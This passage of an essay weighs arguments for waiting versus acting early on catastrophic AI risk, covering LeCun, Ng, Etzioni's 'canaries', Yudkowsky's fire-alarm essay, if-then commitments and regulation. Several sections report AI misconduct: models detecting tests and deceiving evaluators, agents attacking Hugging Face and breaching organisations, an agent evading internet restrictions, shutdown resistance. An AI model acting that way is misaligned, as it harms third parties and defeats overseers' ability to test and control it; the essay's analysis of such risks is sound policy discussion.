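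Littman complained that people working on AI risk made deductions that were consistent with one another but untested against the world. When his interviewer asked whether he meant MIRI, he said its work was an example of the approach he doubted, though he was not trying to single it out. He thought that if people could not tell whether such work was progress, it probably wasn't. In early 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research because it considered research very unlikely to succeed in time.

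The theory helped to define the shutdown problem, and testers now check whether language models resist being switched off. Its defenders can also argue that it was meant for machines that do not exist yet, so its absence from present ones proves little. Alan Turing similarly worked out in 1936 what a general-purpose computer could and could not do, before anyone had built an electronic one.

The two cases differ mainly in what they assumed about the machine. Learning from preferences assumes almost nothing about its internal design. It needs only behaviour that people can compare, which a robot, a game-playing program and a chatbot all produce. The theory of idealised agents assumed a particular internal design, and the industry then built something else. The preference researchers could also find out within an afternoon whether an idea worked, because they had machines to test it on. Their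 work contradicts the premise that safety research must wait for the final design, though it supports Littman's demand that people test their ideas on something.

Two cases chosen in hindsight cannot establish a rule, and the method that succeeded depends on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad. If a system's work becomes too complicated for its judges to follow, they will reward whatever looks right, as they did with the robot hand. A method can therefore keep working through every change of design before superintelligence and fail once it arrives.

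### Rules written too soon

LeCun has also used the jet analogy against regulation. According to CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous*, he compared regulating AI to regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s, some 15 years before the first jet flew. The United States began regulating aviation around then, with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the federal government licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated accidents. The law wasn't about jets, but by the time they arrived, officials had a quarter of a century of practice at inspecting aeroplanes. LeCun could fairly reply that aeroplanes were already killing people in 1926, so Congress was responding to a present harm and prepared for jets by accident.

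Rules for a machine that nobody has built are harder to write, because lawmakers have to decide what the rules cover before anyone knows which features matter. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller, more specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The policy analyst Dean Ball also opposed the bill, but a year later he supported its successor, SB 53, because he was impressed by what newer "reasoning" models could do.

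This difficulty is most acute for proposals to stop superintelligence altogether. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) tries to get around it by controlling how developers make AI. He proposes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, ban large-scale training and restrict research, partly to allow more time for safety work. Inspectors could count chips without knowing what kind of AI they would be used to build. But Scher admits that verifying compliance would be hard, particularly telling harmless AI from dangerous AI. A ban on large training runs also assumes that danger comes with scale. If LeCun is right that the decisive idea is still missing, such a treaty might forbid much harmless work and fail to stop the dangerous system.

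Ng's main complaint about regulation is about who benefits from it. Economists use the term *regulatory capture* for cases where an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. In October 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted his charge that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Open-source models, which anybody may download, use and modify, often for free, threaten companies that have spent billions on their own models. Ng said he supported thoughtful regulation. Elon Musk replied that the danger came from supercomputer clusters costing billions, not from "some startup in a garage".

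That December, Ng told a US Senate forum that big companies were using fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). Global Venturing reports that he later called the EU's AI law a gift to large American companies because it keeps their smaller competitors out. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reports that he repeated the charge in September 2026, "quite dismayed" by the wave of warnings that followed Coxon's resignation. The investor Steve Eisman said that AI companies had nothing to protect them from competition and were "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation".

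Alexander answers that the companies' critics are at least as frightened as the companies. He cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, each gave up or risked a fortune in shares to speak out. In 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei was debating how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity. Constantin's outlet reported on the posts that followed Coxon's and found people imitating one another but no coordinated campaign.

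This is strong evidence that most of the people giving warnings believe them. But an honest belief can still lead to a rule that suits the believer's employer, which is a weaker charge. OpenAI could easily afford a $5 million safety test that would put a ten-person company out of business, whatever the motives of those who asked for it. People also have commercial reasons to oppose rules. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, says safety is "an engineering problem, not a legal one", and Mark Zuckerberg thinks competition and liability already give the laboratories enough reason to be careful. LeCun also runs an AI company. These motives are a reason to read everyone carefully, but they are little help in deciding who is right about the danger.

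Ng also opposes early rules because of what people would lose. He told a World Economic Forum (2023) panel that if lobbyists succeeded in shutting down open source, there would be "a lot of losers and a tiny number of winners", with almost every country among the losers. In *Keep Open Source Free*, a letter to his readers, he explained that he believes the world is better off with more intelligence, whether human or artificial. He accepts that people can use intelligence for bad ends, but thinks humanity has become much better off as it has become smarter.

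Russell replies that accidents forfeit benefits too. After Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, several countries gave up nuclear power or planned to. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. The same history can also support Ng's side, since many people blame the decline of nuclear power on excessive fear and the rules it led to.

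How much anyone loses depends on the size of the risk as well as the burden of the rule, and Ng's estimate of the risk is unusually low. He told the Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. With about eight billion people alive, that equals an average of about 800 deaths per century, which would hardly justify any restriction now or later. Most of the researchers in Grace's survey gave a figure at least a million times higher, though for a somewhat broader outcome. Someone who accepts Ng's estimate has little need of an argument about timing, but his conclusion about regulation depends on that estimate, so people who reject it can't rely on his conclusion.

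### Rules that ask only for disclosure or testing

Most of these objections are strong against bans and licences but much weaker against rules that require companies to test their models and publish the results. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. It does not prescribe a technique, so a change in AI design would not make it obsolete. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenues above $500 million, so they would not apply to Musk's startup in a garage.

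Constantin points out that Europe's AI Act, in its list of systemic risks, puts loss of control in the same paragraph as the cyberattacks and weapons that worry more practical critics. The law presumes that a model carries such risks once its training has used more than 10^25 calculations, which only a well-funded developer can afford. By November 2026, Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *When The Chips Are Down* was listing reports that New York's AI safety law had brought OpenAI and Anthropic under new oversight and that Australia planned to make companies report AI breaches.

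Ng wants the industry to improve its testing and safeguards, so a law requiring testing would compel companies to do something he recommends, though he could still object to the compulsion. The thresholds only partly protect open source, because the most capable open models come from large developers, and a company that is held responsible for a model after strangers modify it may decide not to release it.

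Disclosure rules are also weak. A company can publish an excellent account of a danger and still release the model. It usually chooses its own tests, and a regulator without technical staff may not notice what they leave out. The case for such rules is that they impose little burden if the danger turns out to be remote, and that they give governments the information they would need to write better ones. Whether governments should wait for that information before adopting stronger measures is part of the argument about warnings.

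### Crying wolf

Some people who take catastrophic risk very seriously worry that early alarms will make later ones less credible. Suppose dangerous systems are twenty or thirty years away, but the public hears this decade that AI may kill everyone, and politicians stake their reputations on the warning. If no catastrophe followed, people would remember how foolish the warning looked and would not listen to new ones when the danger was close.

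Coxon took that risk when he warned that AI companies could "kill us all by the end of the decade". If humanity is still here in 2030, many people will treat his warning as refuted, although he said only that it could happen. Some people tired of the subject much sooner. His post reached 150 million views, and according to Constantin, technology workers were joking about it within days by writing mock resignations that replaced extinction with something absurd.

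The usual answer is to warn in probabilities. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years thinks a decade without one is 90% likely, so a quiet decade is only weak evidence against them. But this depends on how newspapers report the warning. Littman (2015) described the coverage of an open letter from that January, which called for more attention to making AI beneficial and avoiding its pitfalls. One headline was "Artificial Intelligence Experts Pledge to Protect Humanity from Machines". Journalists took the mild statement that AI systems "must do what we want them to do" as an admission that researchers might be building something nobody could control.

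Another, more hopeful reply is that the public will probably not forget about AI. If the systems of 2035 are far more capable than today's, a person who worried in 2026 will look early rather than silly. But by then most people will have used AI every day for years without great harm, and they may reasonably conclude that it is safe.

The objection has most force against dated predictions of doom and very little against research, which can proceed without public alarm, as it did when Christiano and his colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Regulation is harder to separate from alarm, since legislators seldom act on a danger their voters have never heard of. People who want rules early therefore have to accept some risk of being disbelieved later, but they can reduce that risk by asking for measures, such as incident reports, that will still seem sensible if the catastrophe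 does not come.

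## The view that there will be warning and time to respond

Unlike Ng and LeCun, who doubt that early work achieves anything, Oren Etzioni would wait because he expected people to see the danger coming. Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, made this argument in a February 2020 MIT Technology Review article. A critic's point-by-point *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reproduces the full text. Etzioni listed developments that he called canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. None had happened yet. If one did, he wrote, there would be "ample time before the emergence of human-level AI" to design reliable off-switches and to decide which lines AI must not cross. Until then, he thought, talk of catastrophe distracted people from AI's effect on jobs and from discrimination in sentencing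 and credit scoring.

Unlike most people who want to defer concern, Etzioni said which events should start it, so anyone can check whether they have happened.

### Etzioni's canaries in 2026

Etzioni rejected two popular candidates. If a machine passed the Turing test, in which a person cannot tell it from a human in conversation, he thought human-level AI would already be here, which is too late for a warning. He dismissed victories at games such as Go because people had framed the problem and designed the solution before the machine started. He proposed these four signs instead:

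1. AI that sets its own learning problems. Etzioni's example was a learner who wants to stop depending on her parents, decides to take driving lessons, notices that she parks at the wrong angle and practises that. He thought machines did only the final calculation, after people had set everything up.
2. Self-driving cars that match human drivers, even in unusual situations such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street.
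3. AI doctors that interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. Reading scans better than a radiologist would not count.
4. A substantive conversation with an assistant like Amazon's Alexa. Etzioni told Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because "it" was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa had no answer. Puzzles of this kind, where a reader needs everyday knowledge to see what a pronoun refers to, are called Winograd schemas.

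The warning sign that Etzioni tied to conversation has now appeared. There was already evidence of it when he wrote, since researchers at his own institute had reported about 90% accuracy on the original Winograd schemas, close to human scores. ChatGPT was released less than three years later. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had volunteers chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was which. The volunteers picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to act like a particular kind of person, as the human 73% of the time. This was a short form of the test that Etzioni thought would mark the arrival of human-level AI, but few researchers concluded that it had arrived.

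Progress in driving and medicine is harder to judge. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and the company reports far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause on the same streets. But the cars operate only in areas the company has prepared for, and in October 2026 LeCun still cited a car that can drive itself anywhere as something nobody had built. In medicine, Google researchers reported in 2024 that their chatbot AMIE diagnosed more accurately than 20 primary-care doctors when both consulted by text with actors playing patients. The study did not test physical examinations or include patients who would not type.

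Of Etzioni's warning signs, the first is the furthest from appearing. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction, while people still set the priorities, the part Etzioni cared about. In the two case studies of research agents that Narayanan and Kapoor helped publish that summer, the agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

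### From a dead canary to enough time

Suppose a warning sign appears L years before dangerous AI arrives, people take R years to agree that it has appeared and that it matters, and protection takes P years to prepare. If serious work begins only after people agree, protection will be ready in time only if R + P < L. Etzioni called L "ample" without estimating it, and he didn't discuss R. He named two preparations, off-switches and red lines, and implied that both were quick.

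The choice of canaries makes L smaller, because an AI that could do a doctor's whole job would already have much of the general ability that Etzioni meant by human-level. The *Response to Oren Etzioni* agreed that such systems would be good signs that human-level AI was near, but asked whether people shouldn't start preparing before then. Better canaries would not remove the trade-off between early warning and strong evidence. A sign that appears decades ahead is weak evidence because so much still has to happen, and signs strong enough to convince sceptics tend to come late.

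Miners could rely on canaries for warning because the physiologist John Scott Haldane had exposed small animals and himself to carbon monoxide in the 1890s and found that the animals succumbed much sooner. Nobody can measure the warning time for human-level AI in this way, because there has been no earlier case to measure.

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, tried to choose warning signs more systematically. They proposed asking a range of experts which milestones a form of AI would have to pass, then mapping which milestones make others possible. The best warning signs, or "canaries", are milestones that lead directly to many others, because progress on them would allow progress in several areas at once. This gives people a reason to watch one development over another, but the map still depends on the experts' picture of how AI will develop, and it doesn't show how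 long it will take to get from one milestone to the next.

The conversation canary is one piece of evidence for Etzioni's view. About four years after ChatGPT appeared, most researchers still do not think human-level AI is here, so the canary's collapse did leave some time to respond. How people used that time is less encouraging. MIRI's problem of making a machine accept being switched off has no accepted general solution. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the two countries had announced further talks and a channel for AI incidents, but no red line.

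Etzioni also compared planning for unlikely disasters to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should act as if God exists because hell would be infinitely bad. He said that such an argument can justify almost anything. His critic answered that people wear seatbelts even though a car crash today is much less likely than dangerous AI arriving soon. Etzioni's article had appeared about two weeks before the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic, and the critic also applied its reasoning to disease control. Since pandemics start as local outbreaks, the same reasoning would let a government cut its disease agency's budget and restore it once an outbreak began to spread.

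### Learning from small failures

Someone can reject Etzioni's list and still accept the more general idea behind it, that if AI improves gradually, weak systems will fail before strong ones do. A clumsy agent that deletes a company's files gives engineers, insurers and legislators a chance to learn before an agent can do something much worse. OpenAI has long defended its practice of releasing successive models partly on these grounds. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, made the related point that people will have to solve limited versions of AI safety before Etzioni's self-driving cars and AI doctors are in general use. The commenter added that whether those solutions would carry over to AGI is a separate question.

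There is good evidence for this mechanism, including the Comet investigation and the incidents of summer 2026, after which Kapoor and Narayanan revised their views.

But gradual progress may still be fast. In 2018 Christiano proposed defining a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world step by step, as one where world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, against about 3% today. Takeoff could be slow in this sense and still leave only a few years to learn from mistakes, which is a short time for a legislature to act.

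People can also mistake small failures for evidence of safety. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in booster rockets after flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable to the managers who approved the next launch. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that Challenger had flown successfully nine times, and warn that a long record of benefits without major harm can reassure people until a disaster happens.

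Unlike booster seals, AI models can sometimes tell a test from real use. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), they now do so more often, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release. When a weak system tries to deceive its testers, developers catch it and correct it. If the correction works only on behaviour they can detect, a stronger system could pass every test by deceiving them without being caught. Developers would then stop seeing small failures just as the danger grew.

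### Smoke, alarms and permission to react

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued against waiting for a warning in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He started with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in questionnaires in a waiting room, then fed smoke in through a wall vent to see whether anyone would report it within six minutes.

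Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke. When three students who had not been told about the smoke sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups. If each of the three had behaved as people did alone, the chance that at least one would report it would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. When a student sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, only 10% reported it. Being together made the students less safe, and some stayed in their seats coughing.

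Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to seem calm while checking the others, who also seem calm. Smoke is evidence of fire, but anyone who acts on it still risks looking panicky. A fire alarm is weaker evidence than smoke, because most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

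He predicted that AI would produce many warning signs but no clear signal that it was time to act. Any impressive result could mean either that machines have become more capable or that the task was easier than people thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a computer can play chess without much general intelligence. Sceptics can give the second explanation every time, and they have often been right.

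A single warning sign may not settle whether AGI is near. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is less than five years away. A machine then does something that would happen 90% of the time if AGI were that near, and 30% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' theorem, the observer should raise the estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. That is a large increase, but a listener may not notice it, because the observer would still say "probably not within five years."

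The essay's historical examples are of experts who did not realize how close they were to a breakthrough. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky thinks that not knowing how to do something feels the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before. People outside the leading team know even less, but their ignorance doesn't slow that team's progress.

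He once tested this on a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked each of them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One named emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a high score on Winograd schemas. He concluded that if experts could not say with confidence what was impossible in two years, they had no good model behind their claims about decades.

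Wright and Fermi are a selected sample, because Yudkowsky chose two technologies that arrived soon after an expert had doubted them. He concedes that people also said "fifty years" about flight when it really was fifty years away. Since the 1950s, physicists have expected useful fusion power within a few decades. His examples therefore show that an expert's confidence that a technology is far off is poor evidence that it is, but they don't show that AGI is near. The nuclear case also does not support the idea that nobody acts without a warning. Leo Szilard worked out the principle of a chain reaction in 1933, and by 1939 he had persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter about it to President Roosevelt, six years before Hiroshima.

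Grace (2021) disputes the fire alarm metaphor. She points to a filmed rerun of the experiment, in which a real fire alarm rings and people sitting with actors stay put. She thinks alarms work partly because they wake people up, partly because they are unbearably loud, and partly because, in schools and dormitories, an authority will make trouble for anyone who stays. She grants that fear of looking scared makes groups less cautious, but thinks concern normally builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment.

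Grace's examples include the ozone layer. Chemists predicted in 1974 that gases in aerosol cans would damage it, and the United States banned most aerosol uses of these gases in 1978, a clear case of action before visible harm. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica seven years after the ban. The international treaty, though, came two years after that report. Grace also cites the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on limits for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, after a few of them had raised the alarm despite their colleagues' objections.

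Yudkowsky's claim about embarrassment has held up poorly. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By September 2026 such warnings were common on television. No single event produced this change, so Grace's picture of gradual escalation fits better. But Yudkowsky also predicted that people would never agree on how near the danger was, or that the time had come to act, and so far he has been right.

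### Waiting for evidence

Lawmakers know this problem as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is built into industry and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is an example. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of poisoning from the lead additive. The makers suspended sales, and a government committee investigated. In 1926 it found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further study, and sales resumed. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road cars until 1996. The warning had come early, when few cars depended on the fuel, but it was evidence only about factory workers. By the time researchers had evidence about the public,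 oil companies and car makers had spent decades designing around the product.

Bengio and colleagues describe the same choice for AI as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge wanted to avoid the dilemma by choosing technologies that people could alter later. A developer that holds the only copy of a model can easily alter or withdraw it, but cannot withdraw it once it has been available for anyone to download.

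The case for waiting has serious defenders. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado argued in late 2024 that lawmakers should leave the existing rules alone until they understood the *marginal risk* of AI, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with computers. This test is useful because a law against a chatbot protects nobody if a criminal can find the same instructions with a search engine. Seventeen academics, including Narayanan and Fei-Fei Li, wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that policies that commit a country heavily should require strong evidence of the risk they address.

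Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased. It overrepresents harms that are easy to measure and kinds of events that have happened before. Much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect, and they decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers also advise firms not to write down the dangers they find, since the documents could be used in court, so waiting will produce evidence only if someone is required to collect and share it.

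They therefore separate substantive rules, which govern what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count, the United States and Britain each fully met only one of the fifteen in February 2025, by having a government AI institute.

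Their comparison with tobacco is less convincing. They quote three anonymous appeals for more evidence and invite readers to guess the sources, who are a cancer doctor testifying on tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic in 1990 and members of Congress writing about SB 1047 in 2024. The similarity is embarrassing for the members of Congress, but by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already reported that smoking caused lung cancer, so the doctor was resisting evidence that existed. Nobody in 2024 had comparable evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe. People can use similar words to ask for proof whether they are acting in bad faith or the proof doesn't exist. Their complaint is stronger when they point out that five of the seventeen academics did not disclose ties to companies that AI laws might affect.

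The two papers differ little in substance. The seventeen also supported incident reports and monitoring, and asked for strong evidence only before heavy commitments. Neither paper settles what should happen when the evidence arrives, or whether anyone will have agreed on the response beforehand.

### If-then commitments

Yudkowsky complained that people who want to wait never produce a schedule of what they would start doing, and when. An *if-then commitment* is such a schedule. The developer commits that if a model can do X, the developer will delay it unless protection Y is in place. X might be guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and Y might be filters that block such requests and security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model.

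People who think X is decades away lose little by promising now to respond to it, and people who think it is close get that commitment before it happens. The promise also deals with the problem in the smoke-filled room. Grace observed that someone who writes a cautious rule long before any emergency does not look frightened, and that people who follow the rule later need not either.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set such thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists these joint promises among the ways the industry is gradually building safety requirements into its work. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, though most of this risk management remained voluntary.

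These commitments have brought some action. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That is a lower standard of evidence than most opponents of early regulation would accept from a government.

Such a promise can still fail. The test may miss the ability, particularly if the model detects that it is being tested. The threshold may be so vague that the company can argue it has not been crossed. Protection Y may not exist when it is needed, because promising to have it does not shorten P. The company can also change the promise.

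### What the warnings of 2026 brought about

Before the incidents of that summer, Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which was the best-known set of if-then commitments. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge, and Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its account of the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

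A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals do not, the most advanced AI ends up with less careful people. But the new condition removes the protection when it would matter most, in a close race where every company feels it has to release. The change therefore removes important support for any argument for waiting that relies on companies stopping at the right moment.

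The headline was premature, though. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, which had found breaches in its own tests, halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Neither company waited for a law, and Anthropic acted even though it had dropped its pledge.

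OpenAI also acted on a threshold in its safety framework. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached the framework's "critical" level for hacking, and on 1 September it confirmed that the model had. Two days later it began releasing Astra, with the full hacking abilities reserved for a small group of testers. A supporter of if-then commitments can say the system worked as designed, because the test triggered a protection and the public got a restricted product. A critic can answer that the company wrote the threshold, ran the test and judged the protection sufficient itself, then released the model within four weeks of its first statement.

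The August pause did not fix the problem. On 20 September, by OpenAI's account, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. By the end of the month it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a flagship product is expensive, so this is the strongest evidence from 2026 that a warning short of catastrophe can change a company's plans. But the second incident came within weeks of the first pause, which is evidence that the company had restarted before it understood the fault.

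These episodes give some idea of R. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th, and OpenAI worked out on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April. Recognition therefore took between a week and several months, even though the companies were running the agents and had strong reasons to look.

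Governments did less. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. President Trump had rejected the idea of guardrails by the 14th, and later that month said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord under which the companies accept internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. In early October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The usual explanation for this reluctance, set out in Mint, is that neither the United States nor China could sustain a pause because each is desperately afraid of falling behind the other. A clearer warning might not overcome that fear.

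The new state laws, often mentioned as part of the response, came before the incidents. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York settled the final text of its RAISE Act by April 2026, months before the attack on Hugging Face. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Legislators in both states acted on forecasts and milder evidence, so reporting duties were already in law or on the way when the incidents happened.

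Those who expect a warning can fairly object that a few months is too short a time to judge a legislature, and the European Union is a fairer test of how long the full process takes. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the duties on developers of general-purpose models first applied in August 2025, more than four years later. In July 2026, days after the Hugging Face attack, an amendment took effect that postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. To leave time for a law of that kind, a warning would have to come at least four years before the danger, and drafting would have to begin the same day.

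## The view that other problems are more urgent

Someone could expect dangerous AI within years, think early safety work is useful, and doubt that any warning will come in time, yet still put other problems first. One version of this view is that people should deal with the harm AI already does before they worry about a catastrophe it might cause. Another is that problems such as poverty, climate change and pandemics should come before AI risk altogether. A person can hold one version without the other. An aid worker who cares most about malaria, for example, may have no view on whether biased hiring software matters more than extinction.

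### Present harms before possible catastrophes

When Geoffrey Hinton began warning about AI in May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered that AI's risks were "real and here now, not in a science fiction future", and that experts had been describing them for years. In one well-documented case, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to choose which childcare-benefit claims to check, and treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

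People who put such harms first can point to actual victims, a known cause and remedies that a court or regulator could order now. Nobody can do that for extinction by AI. These harms also tend to fall on people with little power to resist them, which makes them unjust.

The best-known statement of this view is *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial published in the journal Nature in June 2023. Its editors objected mainly to the effects of doomsday talk. They thought the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race to build one, which brought technology companies investment and weakened the case for regulating them. They also thought it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. According to *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the editors wanted the coming British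 summit on AI to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most exposed to them. The post accused the editors of dismissing the risk of doomsday without engaging with it.

The worry about a race has held up well, since fear of falling behind China is now the usual American reason for not slowing down. The claim about regulation has held up less well, because California's SB 53 and the European rules on systemic risk both grew partly out of concern about catastrophe. Andrew Ng, who also dislikes doomsday talk, has the opposite complaint, that it leads to too much regulation.

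Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called the editorial "a serious failure of judgement" because the editors had not considered what would follow if they were wrong. The title of a later paper about the same editorial, *Big bang, low bar*, refers to the principle that the larger a possible loss is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. If a precaution costs c and would reliably prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is greater than c/L. The editors could reply that talking about extinction can also do harm, since it may raise the risk of extinction if it speeds up an arms race. But that is a reason to discuss extinction carefully rather than to stop discussing it.

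Ethan Mollick's version is harder to answer because he accepts the risk. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he told Mills in November 2026, then said that "1,000 other things" worried him and were already going to happen. He wants the government to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. He also points out that AI is damaging schools but could become a tutor for every child. Most chief executives he meets do not know what to do with AI, and most do not want simply to automate everything. If he is right, this is a good moment to influence them, because firms will find it harder to change course once they have reorganised around one way of using AI.

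### Urgent and important

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an early statement of the second version, replied to the 2023 declaration on extinction that the heads of the leading AI companies had signed. It argued that global priorities should be "not only important, but urgent", and gave three examples: Covid-19 was still spreading, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. It added that if the signatories really thought present systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to governments.

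A problem is important if a lot is at stake, and urgent if people lose a lot by dealing with it later. A problem can therefore be urgent even if the harm is far off. A 25-year-old worker won't face poverty in old age for another forty years, but each year without saving makes it harder to prevent. When people delay action on a continuing harm such as malaria, they lose the lives they could have saved in the meantime. When they delay preparing for a future disaster, they lose whatever protections they no longer have time to put in place. The challenge to the signatories therefore works against anyone who thinks the next model may kill everyone, but not against someone who thinks the danger is ten years off and preparation will take nearly as long.

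### Comparing problems at the margin

Even two urgent problems compete for money. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, compare problems by three factors. *Scale* is how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem. *Tractability* is how much of the problem people would solve by increasing the resources devoted to it by a given percentage. *Neglectedness* is how large a percentage increase one more dollar represents, which is greater when few others are paying. Multiplied together, they give the good that the extra dollar does:

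good per extra dollar = (good ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

The comparison is "at the margin", meaning it concerns the next dollar rather than the whole budget. A donor may think malaria is a worse problem than a rare disease and still fund work on the rare disease, if others have already funded the most useful work on malaria.

Suppose a donor has $10 million to spend either on fighting a disease that kills a million people a year or on preventing a disaster that has a 2% chance of killing a billion people in twenty years' time. These numbers are invented, though the assumed cost of saving a life from the disease, $5,000, is close to a real estimate for malaria nets.

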